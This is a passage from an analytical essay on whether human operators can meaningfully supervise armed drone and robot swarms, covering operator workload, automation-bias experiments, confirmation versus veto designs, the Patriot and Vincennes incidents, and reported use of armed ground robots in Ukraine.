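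They suggest adding drones gradually and removing them in one large step. An operator could add drones gradually when sending in reinforcements, but she could seldom follow the advice on removing them in combat, because the enemy partly determines when drones are lost.

The researchers also point out that software could report a missing drone automatically, and that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems. The study measures how well people keep track of moving dots, so it does not show that one person can supervise 24 drones.

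### What operators know about their swarm

The study by Wattearachchi and colleagues measured awareness more directly. In it, 31 people used a tablet to steer 20 simulated robots around hazards. Each person did six five-minute tasks: two with scattered hazards, two with moving ones and two with spreading ones. During each task they answered 28 questions, such as where the robots were and where they would be in a few seconds.

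In the second round of tasks, people with higher awareness scores tended to get the robots closer to the target, with a moderately strong correlation of −0.61 between score and final distance. Scores on questions about where things were and what would happen next were more closely related to this result than scores on questions about understanding the current situation. This doesn't show that awareness caused the better results, since quick learners might do well on both the questions and the tasks.

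Practice helped only with some hazards. On the second attempt, the typical distance between the centre of the swarm and the target fell from 7.8 metres to 2.5 with scattered hazards, but rose from 2.4 metres to 9.5 with moving ones. An army that trained its operators against fixed obstacles might therefore learn little about how they would cope with a moving enemy.

People's ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with their performance. The paper also gives a correlation of −0.51 between these ratings and measured awareness, which would mean that the people who knew most tended to feel least aware. Its text states the opposite, so either the number or the text is wrong. Either way, asking operators how aware they are seems to be a poor way to measure their awareness. The swarm commanders at Fort Campbell also tended to rate their workload lower than sensors measured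 it.

*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) reports further results from the same 31 people. The researchers had based the tablet display on ten design principles, such as reducing what the operator has to remember and directing attention to what matters. At least one robot ended within 12 metres of the target in 98% of tasks, but all the surviving robots got that close in only 19%. People lost six or more of their 20 robots in almost half the tasks. Losses were highest with moving hazards, where the median was seven robots.

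Everyone in the study used the same display, so the study can't show how much the ten principles helped. It also measured success by whether at least one robot reached the target, which suits a search where the other robots are expendable, but not a series of strikes, where every strike must hit the right person.

### Reducing the load

In the invented example, the operator had more than three times as much work as she had time for. Designers could cut the number of nominations, order them better or share them among more people. Most of these changes leave her knowing less about the person she is asked to approve as a target.

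*Filtering* means that the software sends the operator only its stronger matches. To get from 9.6 nominations a minute to 2.1, it would have to hold back 78% of them. If the robots can't fire without confirmation, they won't shoot anyone the software holds back, but one of those people may be a real gunman who then shoots a soldier. The operator also stops seeing the doubtful cases, so she may never find out that the software keeps mistaking brooms for rifles in poor light. If every picture she gets has a high confidence score, she may also develop automation bias, accepting the software's recommendations without enough checking.

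*Ranking* determines which robots wait but doesn't reduce the total work. Olsen and Goodrich compare the ways of choosing the next robot to the ways a guard can watch security cameras. If the screen cycles through all the cameras, the guard can miss a quick intruder. If the guard picks the camera, picking takes time, and more cameras make it slower. If software picks the camera with the most movement, it will keep showing the guard trees on a windy night. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, propose measuring both how long operators take to choose the next robot and how often they choose the best one.

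Ranking possible strikes by confidence would put the easy cases first and leave the hard ones until the pictures were old. Ranking by danger makes more sense, but the software has to estimate the danger, and it may rate a man with a broom as highly as a man with a rifle. Olsen and Goodrich add that automatic selection can slow people down because they have to work out why the software picked a case. An operator might see a person in a doorway, for example, without having followed what happened there.

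*Grouping* is most useful when several drones report the same man. If three drones report each target on average, merging their reports cuts 9.6 nominations a minute to 3.2. Utilisation falls to 1.07, which is still too high, but the operator gets three views of each target. However, the software may merge reports of two different men, so that she looks at one and approves both. Grouping people just because they stand near one another is much worse. If six men share one 20-second review, each gets just over three seconds, and she approves people she has barely looked at.

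Adding reviewers would keep the full 20 seconds for each target. Dividing 3.2 by 0.7 gives 4.6, so the swarm would need five people to check targets, plus someone to command it. Reviewers who see only pictures would know less about the surroundings than a commander who has watched the street for an hour. For example, they may not know that medics went into the building two minutes ago. But an army can fix that with a shared map and a radio, which is easier than doing a 20-second check in four seconds.

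Merging duplicates, adding reviewers and sending fewer drones therefore look like the best options. Their main drawback is commercial and military rather than technical. Six people for 96 drones is still an impressive ratio, but it falls short of having one operator for the whole swarm.

### From simulated tasks to armed robots

The queue arithmetic applies to armed robots with little change. If reviewing a target takes 20 seconds, one person can't review ten a minute, whether the pictures show casualties or gunmen. People would probably still fail to notice problems too, since arming a drone doesn't make it easier to spot on a crowded map when it goes silent.

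The specific numbers are much less likely to hold in other settings. Olsen and Wood found that some paid students made no real effort until there were prizes to win, and fan-out then rose markedly. Soldiers in danger would be better motivated than the students, but also more frightened and more tired. The simulated robots in the maze also never crashed or broke down, unlike the real ones at Fort Campbell.

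Even Cummings and Mitchell's strike simulation left out the hardest part of a strike, which is deciding whether a stranger is a fighter. Participants received their targets in advance. Before a weapon could fire, the drone had to be armed, at the right target and within the right period. Participants had to keep to a schedule and judge whether each shot was appropriate under those rules. Their average interaction of 82 seconds is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to decide whether someone is a fighter.

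What counts as "acceptably well" in the definition of neglect time also depends on the task. Crandall and colleagues explain that a higher standard shortens neglect times because a robot drops below it sooner. An armed robot that has drifted towards a schoolyard needs attention at once, whereas a robot neglected in a maze wastes a few seconds. If a stricter standard cut the scouts' neglect time from 180 seconds to 60 and nothing else changed, an operator who could manage ten scouts could then manage only four.

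## How well people check a machine's choice of target

Confirmation protects bystanders only if the operator refuses the wrong targets. An operator who approves every target the machines propose within a second of seeing it never has a backlog, but the robots hit the same people they would have hit without her. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, repeats a common worry that time pressure may make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

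### A thousand contacts

Suppose a pack's cameras pick up 1,000 people in a town, and 20 of them are fighters whom the army may lawfully attack. The software nominates 95% of the fighters as targets, or 19 people, but also wrongly nominates 5% of the other 980, or 49 people. The operator gets 68 nominations, of which about 28% are correct.

When bystanders outnumber fighters by 49 to one, software that classifies 95% of people correctly will still nominate more bystanders than fighters as targets, because even a small share of the bystanders is more people than most of the fighters. An operator who is told the software is "95% accurate" may assume that 95% of its nominations are right.

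The number of bystanders the robots shoot then depends heavily on how well she checks:

| Reviewer | Fighters hit | Others hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Careless: approves 95% of correct nominations and 50% of wrong ones | 18 | 25 | 58% |
| Careful: approves 95% of correct nominations and 10% of wrong ones | 18 | 5 | 21% |

Checking is therefore worth a lot in this example, although even the careful reviewer gets about one strike in five wrong.

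The figures are invented, and the result depends on what share of the contacts are fighters. In a trench system where half of the 1,000 contacts were fighters, the same software would nominate 500 targets, 95% of them correctly. An operator who approved them all without looking would be wrong in only 5% of strikes. A good record in the trenches would therefore be weak evidence that the same operator and software were safe in a town.

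### Two errors, and a problem with good software

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's recommendation too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a strike on someone with a broom. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The software in the example misses one fighter, and an operator who looks only at nominations will not find him. She may also overlook a child standing beside a correctly nominated fighter if the software draws a box around only the fighter.

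People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An operator who refuses correct nominations protects no bystanders and leaves her own side's soldiers facing enemy fighters.

Better software may make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If engineers cut the software's false alarms from 5% of bystanders to 1%, it would wrongly nominate about ten bystanders instead of 49. But if the careful reviewer relaxed and began approving half of those wrong nominations, the robots would shoot about five bystanders, as many as before.

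The number of wrong strikes is the number of targets the machine wrongly nominates multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer approves, so halving either one halves the wrong strikes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* therefore seems to go too far in calling it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology, and in blaming how people use and over-rely on it instead.

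### Approval and veto in simulated drones

Engineers often describe automation on a ten-level scale. At level five, the computer acts if a person approves, and at level six, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. Experiments comparing these two levels have had mixed results.

Cummings and Mitchell summarise two such experiments in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. In both, people supervised up to four simulated drones. In the first, by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, people performed best and understood the situation best when the software waited for their approval. In the second, by Ruff and other colleagues, there was no difference. Cummings and Mitchell criticise both experiments for not distinguishing between automating a drone's flight and automating its mission. The results therefore don't show whether approval helps with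 strikes in particular.

Their own experiment, the simulation described earlier with 12 participants and four armed drones each, also measured wrong strikes. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and a participant who missed the message could destroy the target anyway. Participants made this mistake seven times out of about 36 chances in the busy session and once out of about 24 in the quiet session, a statistically significant difference.

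The participants who had only a veto did best on questions about the current situation, probably because they had less to do. Yet they destroyed more wrong targets than two of the three other groups. Cummings and Mitchell see this as a sign of automation bias, because these participants seemed content to let the computer fire without checking its targets against the latest orders. In a longer report on the experiment, *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found that the veto version did best on several measures but had more cases in which a drone destroyed a friendly target.

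Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Only three people used each version, and the differences in wrong strikes between versions were not significant. The people who fired every weapon themselves, working from a text table, also destroyed more wrong targets than the two middle groups. They weren't leaving the firing to the computer, so they may have been too busy to read their messages.

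The effect of workload is better supported, since all 12 people did both sessions. It matters whether the operator confirms strikes or vetoes them, because an operator who has missed a cancellation can approve a strike on the cancelled target as easily as she can fail to veto one. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that a veto may not be good enough where a mistake would be very serious, as in releasing a weapon, but that high automation may suit reconnaissance.

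### Friend or foe in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised on five aircraft and then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random. They could then change their answer.

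The predicted chance that people would change an answer after AI advice was 20% among those who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew somewhat more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they become aware of its limits as they learn more.

But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was often right. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. The study is better evidence of who takes AI advice than of how many wrong strikes people would approve.

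Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on that advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group.

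These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, their estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These estimates are a better guide to how a reviewer would treat a false nomination.

Even these estimates may be too low. Kahn and colleagues write that they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But they report 516 such trials for the cadets, who had only about 519 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The numbers for the public match in the same way. If the researchers counted every round, some people who got wrong advice had already chosen the wrong answer and had no right answer to give up. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the public 52%, which suggests that the corrected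 estimates would be roughly 11% for cadets and 35% for the public. On those figures, the cadets resemble the careful reviewer in the example, while the public falls between the careful and the careless one.

The same problem would also undermine their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. If a cadet answered correctly at first and the AI then agreed with her, she would count as having rejected its advice because she didn't change her answer.

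A bigger obstacle to applying these results to armed robots is that participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, while a pack's operator sees the software's answer first, as a box and a label on the picture. People who have already given an answer are probably more likely to stick to it, so a real operator may follow wrong nominations more often than the cadets followed wrong advice. The experiment also didn't test errors of omission.

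Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' training explains their results. The cadets took the test three years after the public, when AI was more familiar, and they were much better at recognising the aircraft in practice. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it showed a way forward.

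Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the test described the adviser, human or AI, as thoroughly trained and tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible in general, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment, because advisers described as tested were wrong as often as the others. A manufacturer's claims about testing could therefore affect how carefully an officer checks a picture.

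### When half the nominations go unchecked

So far, the reviewer in the example has had time to check every nomination. Now suppose the 68 nominations arrive over about 11 minutes, one every ten seconds, and the careful reviewer spends 20 seconds on each. She can check only 34 of them in that time. Suppose those 34 include half of the correct nominations and half of the wrong ones.

| | Confirmation | Veto |
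|---|---|---|
| What happens to the other 34 nominations | They lapse | They go ahead |
| Total strikes | About 11 | About 45 |
| Fighters hit | 9 | 18 or 19 |
| Others hit | 2 or 3 | 27 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 21% | 59% |

The operator, the software and the time available are the same in both columns. When the operator must confirm each strike, running out of time reduces the number of wrong strikes without changing the share of strikes that are wrong, but when the operator can only veto strikes, it almost triples that share.

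Under a veto, the machines in this example also hit nine or ten more fighters, which would matter to an army. But they hit about 24 more bystanders, or between two and three for each extra fighter. That ratio would be much lower in the trench system, where about 3% of strikes would be wrong under a veto even if the operator got to only half of the nominations.

A veto can also make careful checking counterproductive. If the careless reviewer spent only ten seconds on each picture and so reached all 68, the robots would hit about 25 bystanders, slightly fewer than the 27 they hit when the careful reviewer reaches half. Telling operators to slow down and look properly would then be good advice under confirmation but slightly harmful under a veto.

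### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Patriot tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles automatically while a crew supervises. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friends from enemies helped cause both accidents. They describe a cascade of machine and human failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of defaulting towards the automated settings made the accidents more likely.

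The crews' organisation had taught them to rely on the machine, so their mistakes weren't simply due to inattention. A crew with that habit will tend to approve attacks it should refuse and fail to veto attacks it should stop. The crews were probably also at a disadvantage because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, as bystanders outnumber fighters in the town, so even a low rate of misidentification was dangerous.

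The two accidents show that supervision can fail with trained soldiers and a system that had been in service for years. They aren't a basis for estimating how often it fails, because shots that crews rightly stopped attract much less attention.

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, and far more people died. They shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment. Telling crews to trust their machines less might have helped in 2003 but would have been bad advice for the Vincennes crew.

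If that account of the Vincennes is right, a stricter rule would have saved the airliner by letting the weapon fire only after the software had nominated the target and a person had agreed. The rule would not have saved the aircraft in 2003, when the machine was wrong and the crews accepted its choice, unless they had also checked that choice properly.

### Would people do better without the machine?

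Defenders of automated targeting can fairly reply that soldiers misidentified people long before they had software. The example partly supports them. A careful reviewer without software would need more than five and a half hours to spend 20 seconds on each of the 1,000 contacts. If she wrongly approved strikes on 10% of the 980 bystanders, that would be 98 people, compared with about five with the software's help.

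This comparison makes the software look better than it is, because it assumes that the person and the machine make unrelated mistakes. The 49 bystanders the software nominates are likely to be those who look most like fighters, such as people carrying brooms, tripods or lengths of pipe, so a person will probably misjudge them more often than bystanders in general.

To test how well people check a machine's choice of target, researchers could assign soldiers at random to search the same mock streets with or without the software, under the same time pressure. Soldiers with the software would either have to approve each strike or be able to veto it. Actors would play the fighters and civilians, and the researchers would count both the wrong strikes and the fighters whom the soldiers missed. Horowitz and Kahn ran a partial version of this test by having people answer before and after receiving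 advice. But their advisers were wrong about half the time, far more often than any army should accept, so the experiment can't show whether a good aid helps.

Such a trial should also report the number of wrong strikes, as well as their share of all strikes. Suppose soldiers without software make four strikes and get one wrong, while soldiers with it make 23 and get five wrong. The second group has a lower error rate, 22% instead of 25%, but kills five times as many bystanders.

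Armies buy this software to attack more targets in less time. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting system, matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also say such software was a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of targets in Iran in a short time.

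### Keeping the check real

A simple time floor disables the approve button until the picture has been on the screen for a set time, such as ten seconds. This would prevent reflexive approvals, but it can't make the operator look at the picture. The evidence for it is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with more heavily hidden aircraft, so it is unclear how much the time mattered. A floor also reduces the number of nominations an operator can reach, so it suits systems where the operator must confirm each target, not those where the machine attacks unless the operator vetoes it.

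Giving the operator independent evidence looks more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs push people to think critically and verify the machine's output for themselves. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. For a pack, the evidence could be a picture from another robot's camera. The display could also hide the software's label until the operator has recorded what she thinks the person is holding, which would put her in the same position as the cadets.

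Making the evidence available isn't enough. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, participants destroyed targets even though messages cancelling those targets were on the screen. A better design would disable the approve button until the operator had dealt with any new message about the target.

A second reviewer can also provide independent evidence. If two careful reviewers both had to approve each strike, and their mistakes were unrelated, the expected number of bystanders hit in the example would drop from about 5 to 0.5, and the share of wrong strikes from 21% to 3%. The army would hit about one fewer fighter and need twice as much reviewing time. But if both reviewers saw the same blurred picture, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little.

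Training probably helps, though the West Point results don't prove it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends that organisations set qualification standards for how well users understand a system. It also concludes from aviation accidents that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so an army shouldn't expect training to make up for a bad display.

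Training also cannot make up for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that senior officers are at fault if they write procedures that require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They suggest something similar happened with Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza to search for suspected fighters. Early reports said reviewers had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think this was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. If so, giving the reviewers more time would not have fixed the main problem.

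An army could test how well its reviewers check targets by mixing pictures of people known to be harmless into the real nominations. Airport security similarly shows X-ray screeners images of fictional weapons. Lyell and Coiera found that people make more errors when automation is constantly accurate, which gives some reason to think that regular false nominations would keep operators alert. But this is an inference, and neither the drone simulation nor the aircraft surveys tested it.

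Test cases should detect careless reviewers fairly well. If each operator gets ten, and a commander steps in when an operator approves three or more, this would catch about 95% of operators who approve half of all wrong nominations and wrongly flag about 7% of those who approve a tenth. The test pictures would have to look like real nominations, and the system would have to ensure that approving one could not fire a gun. Ten test cases would also add about 15% to a queue of 68, so the operator in the busy town would have even less time for the real nominations.

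The commander also has to act on the result. Taking a careless operator off the queue is easy in an exercise, but during an attack there may be nobody to replace her. The commander then has to choose between leaving her there and letting the robots hold their fire.

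## What combat in Ukraine shows

Ukrainian soldiers have used armed ground robots and aerial drones together in combat, but in the reported cases people steered the robots and fired the guns mounted on them. Autonomous swarms have played little part. In July 2026, Robert Tollast, a land-warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, wrote that swarms had appeared in live-fire trials but not "on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields".

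His commentary, RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, calls current practice "single operator, multi-platform". One person directs several machines, but unlike a true swarm, the machines don't work out a response together when something unexpected happens. Washington Technology's *How Ukraine won the first great robot war* (2026) uses the word more loosely, listing "swarming" among the methods Ukraine is using to retake territory.

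Tollast's assessment is fairly believable, because he was urging Britain to buy this technology and combat use of swarms would have helped his case. It also doesn't rule out small groups of coordinated drones. The closest example he mentions is what he calls the "swarm-like" Operation Spiderweb, a 2025 attack on Russian strategic bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones. Bombers on the ground are large and easy to recognise, so planners could choose them as targets well before the drones took off.

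He also recalls a 2007 prediction that one person would never reliably control more than five vehicles, and says one person can now control a hundred. That is progress in directing vehicles, but it does not help the operator check their strikes.

### Two gun robots near Dobropillya

*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region, and hidden in small buildings. Drone operators killed them with three aerial drones and two ground robots carrying heavy machine guns, and no Ukrainian infantry took part.

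This was probably the attack that Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment publicised on 14 July 2026. Gwara Media (2026), citing the regiment, reported the same numbers of gun robots and Russian dead, and said the Russians were in two houses.

The robots were Droid TW 12.7s, tracked machines made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. According to Razomua's *Instead of an assault group — a robot*, they went in first and opened fire, then a heavy bomber drone and an FPV (a small drone that a pilot flies through its camera) finished the attack. In Kramarenko's *The Ukrainian military has shown ground robots armed with machine guns*, the commander of the regiment's drone battalion, identified only as Artem, said that one Russian ran to a neighbouring building, where a heavy drone hit him. Artem added that the Russians had reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising that robots were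 shooting, and that every robot came back undamaged.

The published accounts don't give the number of operators. With two robots and at least three aerial drones, there were probably several, but a crew could also have used some of the machines one after another.

RBC-Ukraine reports that soldiers steered the robot remotely and opened fire themselves. Razomua adds that the Droid combines manual aiming with guidance by AI software, so software may have helped keep the gun on target. If both are right, a person was in the loop for firing, and probably for movement. The robots did not choose their own positions or divide up the work, unlike the packs in the Chinese and American demonstrations, which reportedly do both. It is unclear who gave the order to attack.

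Human control of the trigger also protected civilians less here than it would in the doorway example. The robots were shooting at houses, and a soldier from another unit told 24 Канал that this type of machine gun can fire through brick walls. An operator can't see through a wall to tell a rifle from a broom. Any protection for civilians came from the earlier intelligence that Russian soldiers were inside, which the operator could do little to check with a camera on the robot.

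### Crews, commands and separate jobs

The same soldier commands a company of ground attack robots in the unit NC 13. He and one of his operators described an action in which a single gun robot was waiting for another job when its operators noticed six Russians. The operators opened fire "on command", while FPV drones from another battalion attacked the same men. The action lasted about 20 minutes and used about 400 rounds. The operator said the gun's task was to pin the Russians down, because a man who can't move is an ideal target for a drone.

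At least two people therefore took part in firing one robot, while others flew the drones. The crews coordinated the machines' actions. Firing four hundred rounds at six men suggests that the command covered the whole group, with no separate approval for each man.

Uncrewed weapons depend on more people than their operators. A Ukrainian National Guard corps said it put nobody on the battlefield in an assault near Kupiansk, in which it claimed about ten Russians were killed. But according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, the corps also credited "dozens" of planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and others. Tollast likewise warns against counting only drone operators, since each one depends on drivers and on specialists in communications, bomb assembly and electronic warfare. In the swarm trials at Fort Campbell, a dozen people similarly supported one operator.

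Soldiers also assign the robots' roles in advance instead of letting the robots divide them by auction. Militarnyi's *Ground Drones Help Eliminate Russian Troops in Kostyantynivka* describes how a brigade used one ground robot to draw fire and drove a second, carrying 300 kilograms of explosives, into the building where the Russians were sheltering. Ukrainian infantry then surrounded the building.

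The largest reported attack is much harder to assess. In November 2026, Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* described at least 28 ground robots advancing on Russian positions: 18 with anti-tank weapons, two with grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives to blow themselves up. The details come from Russian sources by way of the Daily Mail and don't include how many people controlled the robots, so each robot could have had its own driver and no autonomy.

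Noone's article discusses four-legged robots only as a future possibility. Tollast told him that they were much more likely than humanoids to reach the front, because they could in theory cross a battlefield fairly easily. The ground robots now fighting in Ukraine mostly look like flatbed trolleys on tracks.

### When the link fails near the target

Remote control needs a link, which is often weakest where the strike takes place. Tollast notes that high-definition video can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres unless another drone or robot relays it. A diving drone also drops behind trees and houses, which can block its signal. Defenders also have good reason to put jammers close to what they want to protect.

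Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second and loses its link 500 metres from the target. For the last 25 seconds, nobody can see through its camera or call it off. The army has three choices:

- It can give up the strike. Tollast says it isn't technically difficult to make drones turn back or take another route when they meet jamming.
- It can move the confirmation earlier. The operator picks the target while the picture is still good, and software follows that target to the end.
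- It can drop the confirmation and let software pick a target when the drone arrives.

Early confirmation works better for a parked lorry than for a man on foot, who could walk 35 metres in those 25 seconds and disappear into a house or a crowd.

For its ground robots, Ukraine has relied mainly on a better link, which avoids the choice. Noone reports that Starlink satellite terminals hold a connection far longer than ordinary radio, partly because they switch quickly between frequencies. Starlink has blocked Russian military use since February 2026. Tollast warned that the system is "not impervious" to jamming, and Noone reports that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block it.

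If they succeed, Ukraine will have a strong reason to make its ground robots more autonomous. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to "probably crack the problem at scale". Noone describes driving as the obstacle, because even the latest machine vision struggles on churned-up ground. A robot that could drive itself through a jammed area could still wait for a person's approval before firing. Waiting is easier for a ground robot than for a drone with a draining battery, although a robot that stands still is an easy target.

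Ukraine's rules currently forbid fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The same article gives a drone maker's account of a one-off test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. If this happened, no person confirmed either strike. The article says the maker "confirmed" the account, but it remains a company's claim about its own product.

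### Should the machine finish the attack alone?

The case for letting it do so is strongest in a trench war. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a drone that turns back leaves an enemy gun firing at those it has. Even mediocre software will hit few bystanders if nearly everyone in front of the trench is a fighter. The usual alternative may be an artillery shell, which can't tell a fighter from a bystander. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rule and would profit if it did, but his interest doesn't make these arguments wrong.

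The front line is often less clear than this. In August 2025, Russian infantry walked past empty Ukrainian trenches and got 15 kilometres behind the line near Dobropillya, as Euromaidan Press (2025) reported. Soldiers of both armies can then be in the same villages, along with anyone who still lives there, so a person's location is weak evidence that they are an enemy. At Kostyantynivka, the Ukrainian infantry closed in immediately after the explosion, so a drone ordered to attack anyone near that building would have endangered them.

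Soldiers have also surrendered to unmanned machines. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade sent several robots loaded with explosives towards a Russian position. According to Deccan Herald, an aerial drone dropped a bomb and one robot blew itself up while the others held back and watched. A cardboard sign reading "We want to surrender" then appeared above the trench. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that the Ukrainians saw the sign through a drone, and that aerial drones guided two survivors into captivity.

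Those two men lived because somebody could read the sign and stop the attack. Software might learn to recognise raised hands, but people will improvise signals it has not learned. Such surrenders may be uncommon, since Ukrainian soldiers told RFE/RL (2025) that Russians ignored calls to give up from loudspeakers on ground robots. Removing the requirement for human confirmation would still take the chance away from anyone who tried to surrender.

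Dropping human confirmation only when the link fails has another problem. Russian jamming, or a loose antenna, would then allow a Ukrainian drone to choose whom to attack. Successful jamming would put the soldiers and villagers near the jammer in more danger.

Early confirmation therefore seems a reasonable response to jamming when the target is a vehicle or a gun and the drone aborts the attack if it loses sight of the target. Dropping confirmation is much harder to defend. It might cause few mistakes on a strip of ground that only enemy soldiers could reach, but drones would still kill men trying to surrender.

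### Chinese officers and the slow chain of command

A target can also escape because permission takes too long. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported in November that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, had run at least four articles since 30 July on giving frontline commanders more freedom to act.

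An October commentary by Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin said that forces in recent wars had missed opportunities because they had to seek approval "level by level" before striking. Shi and Zhao proposed that a frontline unit's authority should widen automatically under a sudden threat and narrow again afterwards. They argued that this would let the unit act faster and keep fighting after a missile had destroyed its headquarters. They would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command.

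In November, two researchers at the Air Force Research Institute cited Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, as an example. They wrote that Ukrainian troops can strike a target without asking again if it is inside their assigned area and they were given the authority beforehand.

These writers want to move decisions from senior officers to junior ones, which is different from handing them to a machine. It could even make human confirmation more practical. Suppose four headquarters in turn each take two minutes to approve a strike, and an operator then spends 20 seconds checking the picture. Removing the headquarters would save 480 of the 500 seconds, while removing the operator's check would save only 20.

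Delegation by area could still weaken the human check on targets. A lieutenant with authority to strike in four streets may look at each target himself, or he may pass that authority on to a pack of robots. If he passes it on, he would be approving a whole class of targets at once, even if calling it delegation by area makes it sound more acceptable.

The Chinese military may not adopt either version. A Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, the commander shares responsibility with a political commissar, and American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide on their own. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that PLA Daily's long-standing promise about human commanders may no longer hold. If the military trusted software more than its lieutenants, it might automate strikes without ever letting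 lieutenants order them.

### What combat reports can establish

Russia and Ukraine both report armed ground robots in combat, and their agreement is good evidence that the robots are being used. On 11 July 2026, three days before the 33rd regiment publicised its attack, Russia's defence ministry said that Ukraine had used two robots with machine guns further south, in the Orikhiv sector. The ministry claimed to have destroyed both, while the 33rd regiment said that all of its robots returned. Both claims could be true, since they probably concern different fights, but relying on one side's reports would give a misleading picture of how often these robots survive.

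The handful of published attacks is far too small and selective to show how often an armed robot completes its task. Ukraine's defence ministry counted more than 66,300 ground-robot missions in the first half of 2026, with the monthly count rising from 7,511 in January to 16,676 in June, but the robots have been used mainly for supply and evacuation. The Dobropillya attack was also an easy test in one respect, because Charter 97, quoting the same battalion commander, reported almost no return fire and no Russian attack drones until the attack was over.

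Claims to be first are especially unreliable:

| Date | Claimed first | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Fully robotic operation without infantry | Institute for the Study of War |
| Summer 2025 | Successful assault using only unmanned machines | 3rd Assault Brigade |
| April 2026 | Capture of a Russian position using only drones and ground robots | President Zelensky |
| July 2026 | Robot assault by air | Trench Art |
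| November 2026 | Mechanised attack by robots alone | Press reports citing Russian channels |

Some of these claims differ slightly, so they could all be true. But Zelensky's claim, in Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026), closely resembles what the 3rd Assault Brigade said it had done the previous summer. The claim in Trench Art's *Ukraine Just Carried Out The First All-Robot Air Assault* is based on a Russian video of a drone carrying a robot loaded with explosives, and nobody knows whether the robot reached its target.

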